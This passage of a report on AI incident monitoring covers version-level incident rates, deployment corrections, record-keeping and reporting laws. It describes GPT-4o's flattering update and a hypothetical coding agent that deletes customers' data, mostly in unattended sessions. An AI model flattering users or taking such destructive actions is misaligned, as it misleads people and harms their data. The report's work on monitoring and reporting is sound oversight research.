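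The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, then spent about 24 hours from Monday restoring the previous version. It initially thought that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had combined to weaken the main reward signal that had limited flattery. User approval was a poor way to detect this fault because people often like being flattered.

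Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in its serving infrastructure that year, which took much longer to find. From 5 August, a routing error sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August, one of which could insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the routing error far more common, and the error peaked two days later.

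Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to read. About 30% of people who used Claude Code during the period had at least one request sent to the wrong type of server, and their later requests were likely to go there too. Others noticed nothing, so the reports seemed to contradict each other.

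Anthropic corrected the routing on the last platform on 18 September, more than six weeks after the error began. Complaint rates for each platform might have narrowed the search earlier. At its peak, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests overall but only 0.18% of those on Amazon's Bedrock service.

The bugs were also hard to reproduce. One appeared or disappeared depending on whether debugging tools were running, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic never reproduced that bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. A replay that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence that a version works correctly, especially if the test system differs from the one customers use.

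Anthropic had similar trouble in 2026, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains. It had made three changes to its coding agent, and none of them affected customers who reached the models directly through its API:

| Change | Started | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default, to shorten delays | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug that kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April |
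| An instruction to write shorter messages | 16 April | 20 April |

Users again noticed the problems first, and neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use of the product initially reproduced them. The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one general decline. Two unrelated experiments had hidden the discarded reasoning from staff, and it took more than a week to find the cause.

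Anthropic found the harm from the instruction by testing the agent with lines removed from its standing instructions. One test showed a 3% drop in performance for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company had tested the instruction for weeks before release, but with a narrower set of tests. It also had Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 review the faulty code behind the discarded reasoning. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not.

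Both companies chose which failures to describe, and neither published incident rates from before and after the changes. Their accounts may overstate how often users notice a problem before the developer does, because a company has less reason to explain a fault that no outsider noticed.

### Choosing a response

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, list measures that a developer can take after releasing a model, from blocking particular users to shutting the model down. They were writing about catastrophic risks, but most of the measures also suit lesser harms:

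| Response | When it fits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Watch more closely | The evidence is weak and the harm is mild | Incidents continue |
| Restrict a use | The harm is concentrated in one setting, tool or group of users | Some customers lose a feature |
| Roll back | An earlier version was safer at the same work | Improvements are lost and old faults may return |
| Withdraw | The harm is severe and no restriction would prevent it | Customers' software may stop working |
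| Notify users | They can protect themselves or repair damage | Frequent false alarms teach people to ignore warnings |

A company can combine these measures, and it can notify users before it knows the cause. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from 27 October, named the model and three affected API services while OpenAI was still checking how the problem affected users.

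Most of the other responses require control over access to the model, so developers largely can't enforce them once people have downloaded its weights. Withdrawal also becomes harder as more customers depend on a model. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of release and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica within three days, before many people had built anything on them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers and customers whose work is critical to safety agree in advance on fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

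They also recommend deciding beforehand what will trigger each response and who can order it. Otherwise a company can choose its threshold after seeing the result. D's incident ratio is 1.9, so a manager who wanted to keep D in service could argue for a threshold of 2, and one who wanted to withdraw it could argue for 1.5. Competition and the risk of angering customers make the higher threshold tempting.

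The invented company might decide in advance that any ratio above 1.5 and outside the 95% limit starts an investigation within two days, and that a single deletion of data with no backup leads to an immediate restriction. Fixed rules can't anticipate every fault, so someone also needs the authority to act when no rule has been triggered. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of Toyota's production line, which any worker can stop by pulling a cord. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI similarly committed to blocking releases because of testers' concerns, even if the measured results look good.

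### What to do about version D

The investigation suggests that D's deletions stem more from how customers use it than from the version itself. Of its 19 deletions, 17 happened in unattended sessions. If the company withdrew D and customers moved the same work to other versions, they would have about 16 deletions instead of 19. If customers kept D but had to watch every session, they would have about 5, assuming D's attended rate of 2.5 per million held across all 2 million sessions.

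The real benefit would probably be smaller, because the jobs that customers leave unattended may be riskier even when someone watches. Many customers would also resent having to watch an agent they had bought to work alone. A narrower rule could let D work unattended but require a person's approval before it deletes anything outside a test environment.

The same rule would help with the other versions, where about 92 of the 128 deletions happened in unattended sessions. If the company applied it only to D, customers might switch to another version that is nearly as likely to delete their data. The company should also keep monitoring D, because the adjusted comparison does not rule out a fault in the model.

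### Whether publishing outliers discourages reporting

A company that expects its product to be named as an outlier has a reason to look less hard for incidents. It could define them more narrowly, hide the complaint button or stop reviewing sessions at random. Its reported rate would fall, and a more careful competitor would look worse. If many companies did this, publishing outliers would make the data less reliable and leave users no safer.

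Australia's registry reduces this problem by publicly naming implants with high failure rates while protecting surgeons' identities. It sends surgeons their results in confidence and does not identify individual surgeons in its reports to hospitals. The staff who fill in the forms therefore have little to fear from recording a failure. After two decades of identifying outliers, the registry still captures nearly all operations.

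This reassurance only partly applies to AI, because hospitals report on implants that other companies make, whereas an AI developer usually holds the records of its own product's failures. The Australian approach would work better if customers and cloud hosts also sent reports, so that a developer could not lower its rate by ignoring incidents. Outside reviewers could check a random sample of sessions for unreported incidents, and regulators could penalise developers for concealing incidents rather than for reporting many. Naming a version only after an independent review would also protect developers from bad publicity over a duplicate report or a faulty log.

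Direct evidence on whether naming outliers reduces reporting is hard to find. But leaving disclosure to manufacturers has a drawback too, since Ren and colleagues found no safety warnings on the manufacturers' websites for any of the 30 implants, including the 21 that other sources had warned about.

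## Records to keep and the rules that require them

The company could investigate version D only because it had recorded which version ran in each session, whether anyone was watching and how each deletion was discovered. It could not have gathered most of this after version D was flagged. The analyses so far depend on four kinds of record: a dated register of versions and configurations, usage totals, incident records and a change log. None of the laws described below requires all four.

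### Four linked records

| Record | Fields | Analysis that needs them |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Version identifier, parent version, dates in service | Rates by version, inherited faults |
| Register | Configuration identifier, with its instructions, safeguards, tools and settings | Separating a fault in the weights from one in the setup |
| Register | Each alias and the dates it pointed to each version | Splitting counts under names such as "coder-latest" |
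| Exposure totals | Date, configuration identifier, channel, number of sessions | Expected counts and running charts |
| Exposure totals | Type of task, supervision, permission to delete | Adjusting for use mix |
| Incident records | Session identifier, configuration and tool version at the faulty action | Counting the incident in the right row |
| Incident records | Dates of the action, harm, report and confirmation | Correcting for delays |
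| Incident records | Severity, definition used, who or what found it | Allowing for changes in detection |
| Incident records | Coded customer, links to related incidents | Overdispersion, checks on a single customer |
| Change log | Time and content of each change to models, tools, safeguards, monitors or definitions | Explaining a sudden rise |

Shared identifiers link the four records. Suppose a customer complains that the invented agent deleted an archive of invoices, and gives the session identifier. The session log links that session to configuration D-07, which the register lists as version D with the standard instructions and file tool 1.5. The change log shows that tool 1.5 replaced 1.4 two days earlier. The exposure totals show 40,000 D-07 sessions since then, with an expected count of 0.2 deletions. A second deletion would be worth a close look, because the probability of two or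 more occurring by chance is below 2%.

Staff should correct these records by adding dated entries instead of overwriting old ones. If reviewers dismiss two of D's 19 deletions as duplicates a month after the flag, the company needs both the original count of 19 and the corrected count of 17 to explain why it acted when it did.

### Keeping totals after deleting personal logs

Session logs can contain names, private code and medical questions, so a company should delete most of them quickly. It can keep its totals for much longer, because an incident rate depends on the sessions only through their number. For a group of sessions with the same underlying rate λ, the logarithm of the Poisson likelihood (how probable the data are at each possible rate) is

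*O* × ln λ − λ × *E* + a constant

where *O* is the number of incidents and *E* is the exposure. Nothing else about the sessions enters the formula. D's 2 million session logs therefore reduce to two exposure figures, 0.8 million attended and 1.2 million unattended sessions, and an incident count for each. Years after deleting the logs, the company could still calculate D's adjusted expected count of 16.

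These totals take up little space. A daily table for six versions, two levels of supervision, ten kinds of task and three channels has at most 360 rows, or about 131,000 a year. The rows don't have to include names or account numbers.

After the deletion, however, the company can't group the sessions in a new way. If an investigator later suspects that D worked on live databases more often than other versions did, the company can't check this with a table that has no column for live databases. It could partly protect against this problem by keeping a random 1% sample of session descriptions, without any text from the conversations. For D, the sample would contain 20,000 sessions. If 30% of them involved live databases, the company could estimate that D had 600,000 such sessions, give or take about 13,000.

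Totals also can't show how much one customer contributed. The earlier check on the customer with eight deletions relied on that customer's session count of 100,000, which the company can copy into the incident record before it deletes the logs.

A company might adopt a schedule like this one, in which the periods are only illustrative:

| Record | Keep for | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text of ordinary sessions | 30 days | Finding and reviewing incidents |
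| Session identifiers with configuration identifiers | 13 months | Late complaints |
| Random sample of session descriptions | 2 years | New questions about use mix |
| Incident records | 5 years | Investigations and legal claims |
| Totals, register and change log | Indefinitely | Comparing new versions with old ones |

The second row can determine whether the company investigates a version. Suppose the company had deleted all its records after 30 days, and customers had complained about four of D's 19 deletions later than that. The company could not have assigned those four to any version. D's count would have been 15, below its upper 95% limit of 17, and nobody would have investigated it.

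A list of session identifiers is still personal data if the company can link a session to someone's account. The company can avoid keeping the list by giving each customer a signed receipt that contains the configuration identifier. Customers can then attach the receipt to any complaint, but this works only if they keep it.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, limits how long companies may keep personal data but doesn't apply to truly anonymous information. A total that covers a single customer may not count as anonymous unless the company merges it with others before deleting the logs. Even aggregation doesn't fully protect data, and Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from protected data. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) notes that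 they were still under negotiation after the AI Act's amendments took effect in July.

### Detecting altered records

A company with a high incident rate might be tempted to delete incidents or move them to a retired version. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. For each new entry *n*, the company calculates

*h*(*n*) = H(entry *n*, *h*(*n* − 1))

where H is a cryptographic hash function and *h*(*n* − 1) is the hash of the previous entry. Changing an old entry changes its hash and every later one. The company could still recalculate the whole chain, so it should send the latest hash to an outsider, such as its auditor, every day. The auditor learns nothing about the incidents from the hash but can later check that nobody has rewritten them.

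Removing an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain, so a company that needs to delete personal data can keep personal records outside it. The chain then holds only a hash computed from each record and a random number, and it remains valid after the company deletes both. Without the random number, someone could guess a short record, such as a name and a date, and confirm the guess by hashing it.

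A hash chain can't reveal an incident that the company never recorded. Outsiders would have to look for missing incidents by reviewing a random sample of sessions or comparing the records with customers' complaints.

### Common telemetry standards

Existing standards provide formats for most of these data. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording how software runs, has conventions for generative AI with separate fields for the model that a program requested and the model that replied. If the provider returns the exact version, one log entry can hold both an alias and the version it pointed to. Other fields cover the conversation, the tool and the number of tokens. W3C Trace Context, another standard, defines how programs pass along an identifier with a request, so the model's log and the tool's log can share it. A company would still need to add its own fields for the configuration,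 permissions and supervision.

To save storage, monitoring software often keeps every session with an alert but only a sample of the others, which can badly distort incident rates. Suppose a million sessions include five wrongful deletions, all with alerts, and the software keeps 10% of the rest. An analyst counting only the stored sessions would find five incidents in about 100,000, or 50 per million, which is ten times the true rate. The company should count sessions before it discards any.

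### Two proposals for incident records

Sidhu and colleagues propose monitoring guidelines that closely match the register and change log above. Companies would log inputs, outputs, version identifiers and configuration settings. They would also keep a complete, time-stamped record of model updates, fine-tuning, deployment approvals, and changes to safeguards and tool access. The log format would make unauthorised changes detectable.

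The same paper includes a template for reports to an outside body. Reporters must give the model's name and version, and one incident identifier links the initial, follow-up and final reports. They also mark each date as known, estimated or unknown, so an analyst could test whether a result depends on estimated dates. But the template has no field for the amount of use. The guidelines list error rates as a possible indicator of an incident's extent, and calculating those rates would require the amount of use, but Sidhu and colleagues don't explain how companies should count or report it.

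*AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), written for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, sets out components for mandatory incident reports, including near misses, existing safeguards and the response to the incident. It relies on system cards, model cards and datasheets for technical information and has no separate field for the model version. A card may name a version, but it can also cover several, as OpenAI's original card for GPT-4 did.

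Dixon and Frase define "exposed population size", one of CSET's components, as an estimate of everyone the incident harmed, so it cannot serve as the denominator of an incident rate. A report on a deletion that affected 40 employees would list 40, whether the agent had run once or a million times.

Exposure fits poorly in an incident report, because most sessions have no incident and so no report. Either proposal could support incident rate calculations if developers also filed regular session counts, perhaps monthly, for each version and setting.

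### The EU AI Act

The EU has the widest set of record-keeping duties, but most cover only systems that its AI Act classifies as high-risk, such as those for hiring, education or medical devices. A general coding agent would usually fall outside this group.

| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can log events automatically | December 2027 or August 2028 |
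| 19 | Providers keep the logs they control for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 26 | Deployers, the organisations using the system, do the same and pass on serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| 49 | Providers register most stand-alone systems in a database | August 2026 |
| 72 | Providers collect and analyse data on performance in use | August 2026 |
| 73 | Providers report serious incidents | August 2026 |

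The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the later dates by postponing three sections of the Act to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Articles 49, 72 and 73 are outside those sections, so they have formally applied since 2 August 2026. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in a postponed section, so the three articles will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

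Most systems already on the market at the later dates will come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterward. Their providers will need a dated change log to show whether it has.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act does not explicitly require logs to include a version identifier. Its most specific rule requires logs for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, to record when each use started and ended. Counting these entries would show how often a system was used, the kind of exposure figure that was missing for wrongful arrests in the United States, but the Act does not require anyone to publish the count.

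Registration under Article 49 requires a trade name and any other reference needed to identify and trace the system, but that reference need not be a version number. Article 72 leaves more to the provider's monitoring plan. The Commission must issue guidance with a template for that plan by 2 September 2027, and could fill much of the gap by including a table for recording the use of each version.

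Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it occurred. According to RGPD's *Article 73*, a copy of the legal text, the provider must report once it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Two providers with identical incidents could therefore file different numbers of reports because one was quicker to accept that its system was responsible. The report is usually due within 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, but within ten days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the first report may be incomplete.

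Sidhu and colleagues say the Commission's draft template covers the product's number in the EU database, its serial or batch number, and its software and firmware versions. These details would be enough to count serious incidents by version if all reports went to one place, but often they won't. Under the Commission's draft guidance, companies in sectors with equivalent rules would report only violations of fundamental rights under Article 73 and send other reports to their usual regulator.

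The 2026 amendments partly reduce this fragmentation. If the same company develops a general-purpose model and a high-risk system based on it, reports usually go to the AI Office, a body within the Commission. The AI Office can also order the company to retain data, which would help if an investigation started shortly before the company was due to delete its logs.

### General-purpose models in the EU

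Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, have had a separate duty to track, document and report serious incidents, whether or not the model is part of a high-risk system. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), excludes these reports, and the Commission has published another template for them.

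Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Under the code, an incident report identifies the model, the harm, the chain of events and any related patterns from monitoring, such as aggregate data on near misses. Providers keep the documentation for at least five years. Their model documentation also lists the publicly available versions and, where possible, a hash or the address of the service. These identifiers are better than those in most of the high-risk rules, but the code doesn't require usage totals for each version.

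### State laws and medical devices in the United States

California's SB 53 has applied to developers of frontier models since January 2026. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report gives the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The law does not list the model's version as part of the report. From 2027 the office will publish annual summaries containing only anonymised and aggregated information.

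New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The final text adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident, according to Sidhu and colleagues, and requires reports within 72 hours. An earlier draft would have covered only much larger harms, such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people. The adopted definition is still so narrow that most model versions should have no incidents, which leaves little basis for comparing them.

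Medical devices have a much broader reporting rule. Manufacturers must tell the FDA, usually within 30 days, about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused or contributed to, and about malfunctions that could do so if they recurred. A separate rule gives most devices a unique identifier, with one part for the model and another for details such as the batch or serial number. Downloaded software can carry its version number in the second part. In principle, the FDA could therefore count reports for each version of an AI device, although many reports lack basic information. Manufacturers do not have to include how often people used each version.

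### NHTSA's crash-reporting order

The closest working example of reporting by version is NHTSA's Standing General Order, which dates from 2021 and received its third amendment in 2025. It covers automated driving systems, which can do all the driving under certain conditions, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive. A company named in the order must report certain crashes if the system was in use during the crash or the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) gives the triggers and deadlines:

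| Crash | Systems covered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or the car hits a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian | Both | Five days after the company learns of it |
| A vehicle has to be towed away | Automated driving only | Five days after the company learns of it |
| Certain less serious crashes with property damage, including those likely to cost more than $1,000 | Automated driving only | 15th of the following month |

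NHTSA used to give companies one day to report the most serious crashes. It extended this to five days because it often didn't follow up for several days, and most companies contacted the agency directly about notable crashes anyway. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash.

The public data include the name of the automation system's version, but a company can claim that name as confidential, along with the written account of the crash and whether the car was within the conditions its system could handle. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency withholds the information while its chief counsel considers the claim. Outsiders then can't group the crashes by version, though NHTSA still can. NHTSA already generates codes that show when two reports concern the same crash or vehicle. A code for each version would let outsiders group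 crashes without learning a confidential name.

The version field has other weaknesses. Companies can use broad labels, and Waymo's reports for ten months contained only three different ones. The order requires an updated report when a company has new information for certain fields, but the software version isn't one of them. A company that later finds it named the wrong version would have no duty under that provision to correct it. The public data also give only the month of each crash, so if a company releases new software on the 15th and hides the version name, outsiders can't tell which of that month's crashes came before the release and which came after.

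The order does not require companies to report how far their vehicles have travelled, how many they operate or how many they have made. NHTSA warns that the published counts are therefore not adjusted for exposure. The counts also depend on how well each company detects crashes. A company whose cars send back crash data automatically can detect crashes more easily than one that relies on complaints from owners.

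### What each rule provides

An incident rate by version needs a numerator (incidents), a denominator (exposure) and an identifier that joins them.

| Rule | Numerator | Denominator | Identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | Only if logged events reveal incidents | Countable for remote biometric systems | No version field |
| AI Act registration (Article 49) | No | No | System reference, perhaps without a version |
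| AI Act monitoring (Article 72) | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan | Depends on the plan |
| AI Act incident reports (Article 73) | Serious incidents | No | Software version, in the draft template |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Serious incidents | No | Model name, with versions in its documentation |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | No | No version field |
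| US device reports | Deaths, serious injuries, some malfunctions | No | Device identifier, sometimes with a software version |
| NHTSA's order | Crashes | No | System version, sometimes hidden from the public |

The missing denominator is the most consistent gap. California's rules for testing self-driving cars, which yield both collisions and miles, are an exception.

### Whether voluntary reporting could be enough

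Companies could share these figures without any new law. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. The best-known voluntary success is in aviation, where a confidential system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs the system and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator generally can't use the reports to punish anyone.

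The railways copied this system, also with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. A trusted operator is therefore not enough to persuade companies to take part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would behave more like airlines than railways, because AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Aviation's voluntary schemes also rely partly on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry.

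The public AI incident databases also show the limits of voluntary reporting. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* reports that neither of the two largest offered any incentive to contribute, and that four named people had submitted about half of the incidents in the AI Incident Database by May 2024. The two databases shared only six fields, which did not include the model version or the amount of use.

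Mandatory reporting brings in reports from companies that would not volunteer them. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers submit 90% of the reports in the FDA's central database because the law requires them to. They also cite a study of US states that made companies report data breaches to the attorney general. It found that complaints of identity theft fell by 10.1% on average. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole had 13.1% fewer complaints about data breaches.

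### Under-reporting when reports bring penalties

Wei and Heim found that fear of liability and uncertainty about the law are among the most common reasons people give for not reporting incidents. In one survey, 72% of doctors were more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that expect litigation may also deliberately keep fewer records, which would damage both their own investigations and the public statistics.

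Wei and Heim note that few reporting systems both help people learn from mistakes and hold companies responsible for them. They suggest that separate systems may be necessary. A regulator could receive mandatory reports of severe harm, while a body without enforcement powers could collect confidential reports of near misses. Near misses would supply most of the data. In one hospital study, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm.

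Dixon and Frase would also make reports of near misses mandatory, because these reports can reveal new risks early and show which safeguards worked. Near misses are easy to overlook, however, which is a drawback when comparing versions. If the penalty for failing to report them were high, companies might switch off the monitors that detect them.

A company has little reason to hide from a court how many sessions a version handled, since that number is not an admission of fault. It does have a reason to exaggerate the number, because a larger denominator lowers the incident rate. A regulator could check the totals against customers' bills or a cloud host's records.

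### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

NHTSA expects about 110 companies to file 9,574 reports a year, including updates, at about two hours each. That comes to 19,208 hours and $2.4 million in labour, or an average of roughly $22,000 per company. The previous version of the order required an estimated 31,319 hours. NHTSA attributes the drop to fewer duplicate and routine reports, a shorter form and companies' greater experience.

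Adding mileage by software version to the reports would probably cost little. If each of the 67 companies that report on automated driving filed a monthly total, and each filing also took two hours, the order would require another 1,608 hours a year, an increase of about 8%, at a cost of about $200,000 for the whole industry. This assumes that companies already know which software each car was running, which they need to know to send out updates.

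Duplicate reporting can be a greater burden than any single form. In US cybersecurity, 22 federal agencies have created at least 45 incident-reporting requirements, some of which overlap. An AI developer could face a similar mixture of state, federal and European forms. A shared format with the same version identifier would reduce the work and let regulators recognise the same incident in different reports.

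Very broad reporting duties also create work for whoever receives the reports. Dixon and Frase exclude general hazards from mandatory reporting because too many reports could overwhelm the system. Companies can exploit vague duties. When NHTSA's rules on documents about safety defects were unclear, car manufacturers denied that problems were related to safety. One later recalled vehicles for the problems NHTSA had identified.

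Publishing only each version's share of use would protect developers' sales figures, but they may also want to keep technical details secret. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national reporting hub that would show sensitive details of AI systems only to government agencies and give the public less detailed data. This protection has to be narrow, because if a company can hide the version name, as NHTSA's order allows, outsiders lose the one field that would let them find a faulty release.

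Privacy concerns apply mainly to incident reports. A description of a conversation about suicide could identify the user even without a name, but a monthly total of such conversations usually could not. NHTSA removes the day of the crash and the last six characters of each vehicle's identification number from its public data. An AI regulator could similarly publish coded fields and keep the descriptions confidential.

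Wei and Heim did not do a full cost-benefit analysis, so their cases show which designs have worked but not whether AI reporting would be worth its cost. The argument for mandatory reporting is strongest for totals of use by version, which large developers can report cheaply but almost nobody publishes voluntarily. It is weaker for small developers. At the invented peer group's incident rate, a company with 50,000 sessions a year would have too few incidents for anyone to detect even a doubled rate from its reports alone. A legal duty could start above some level of use, with smaller companies reporting only severe incidents.
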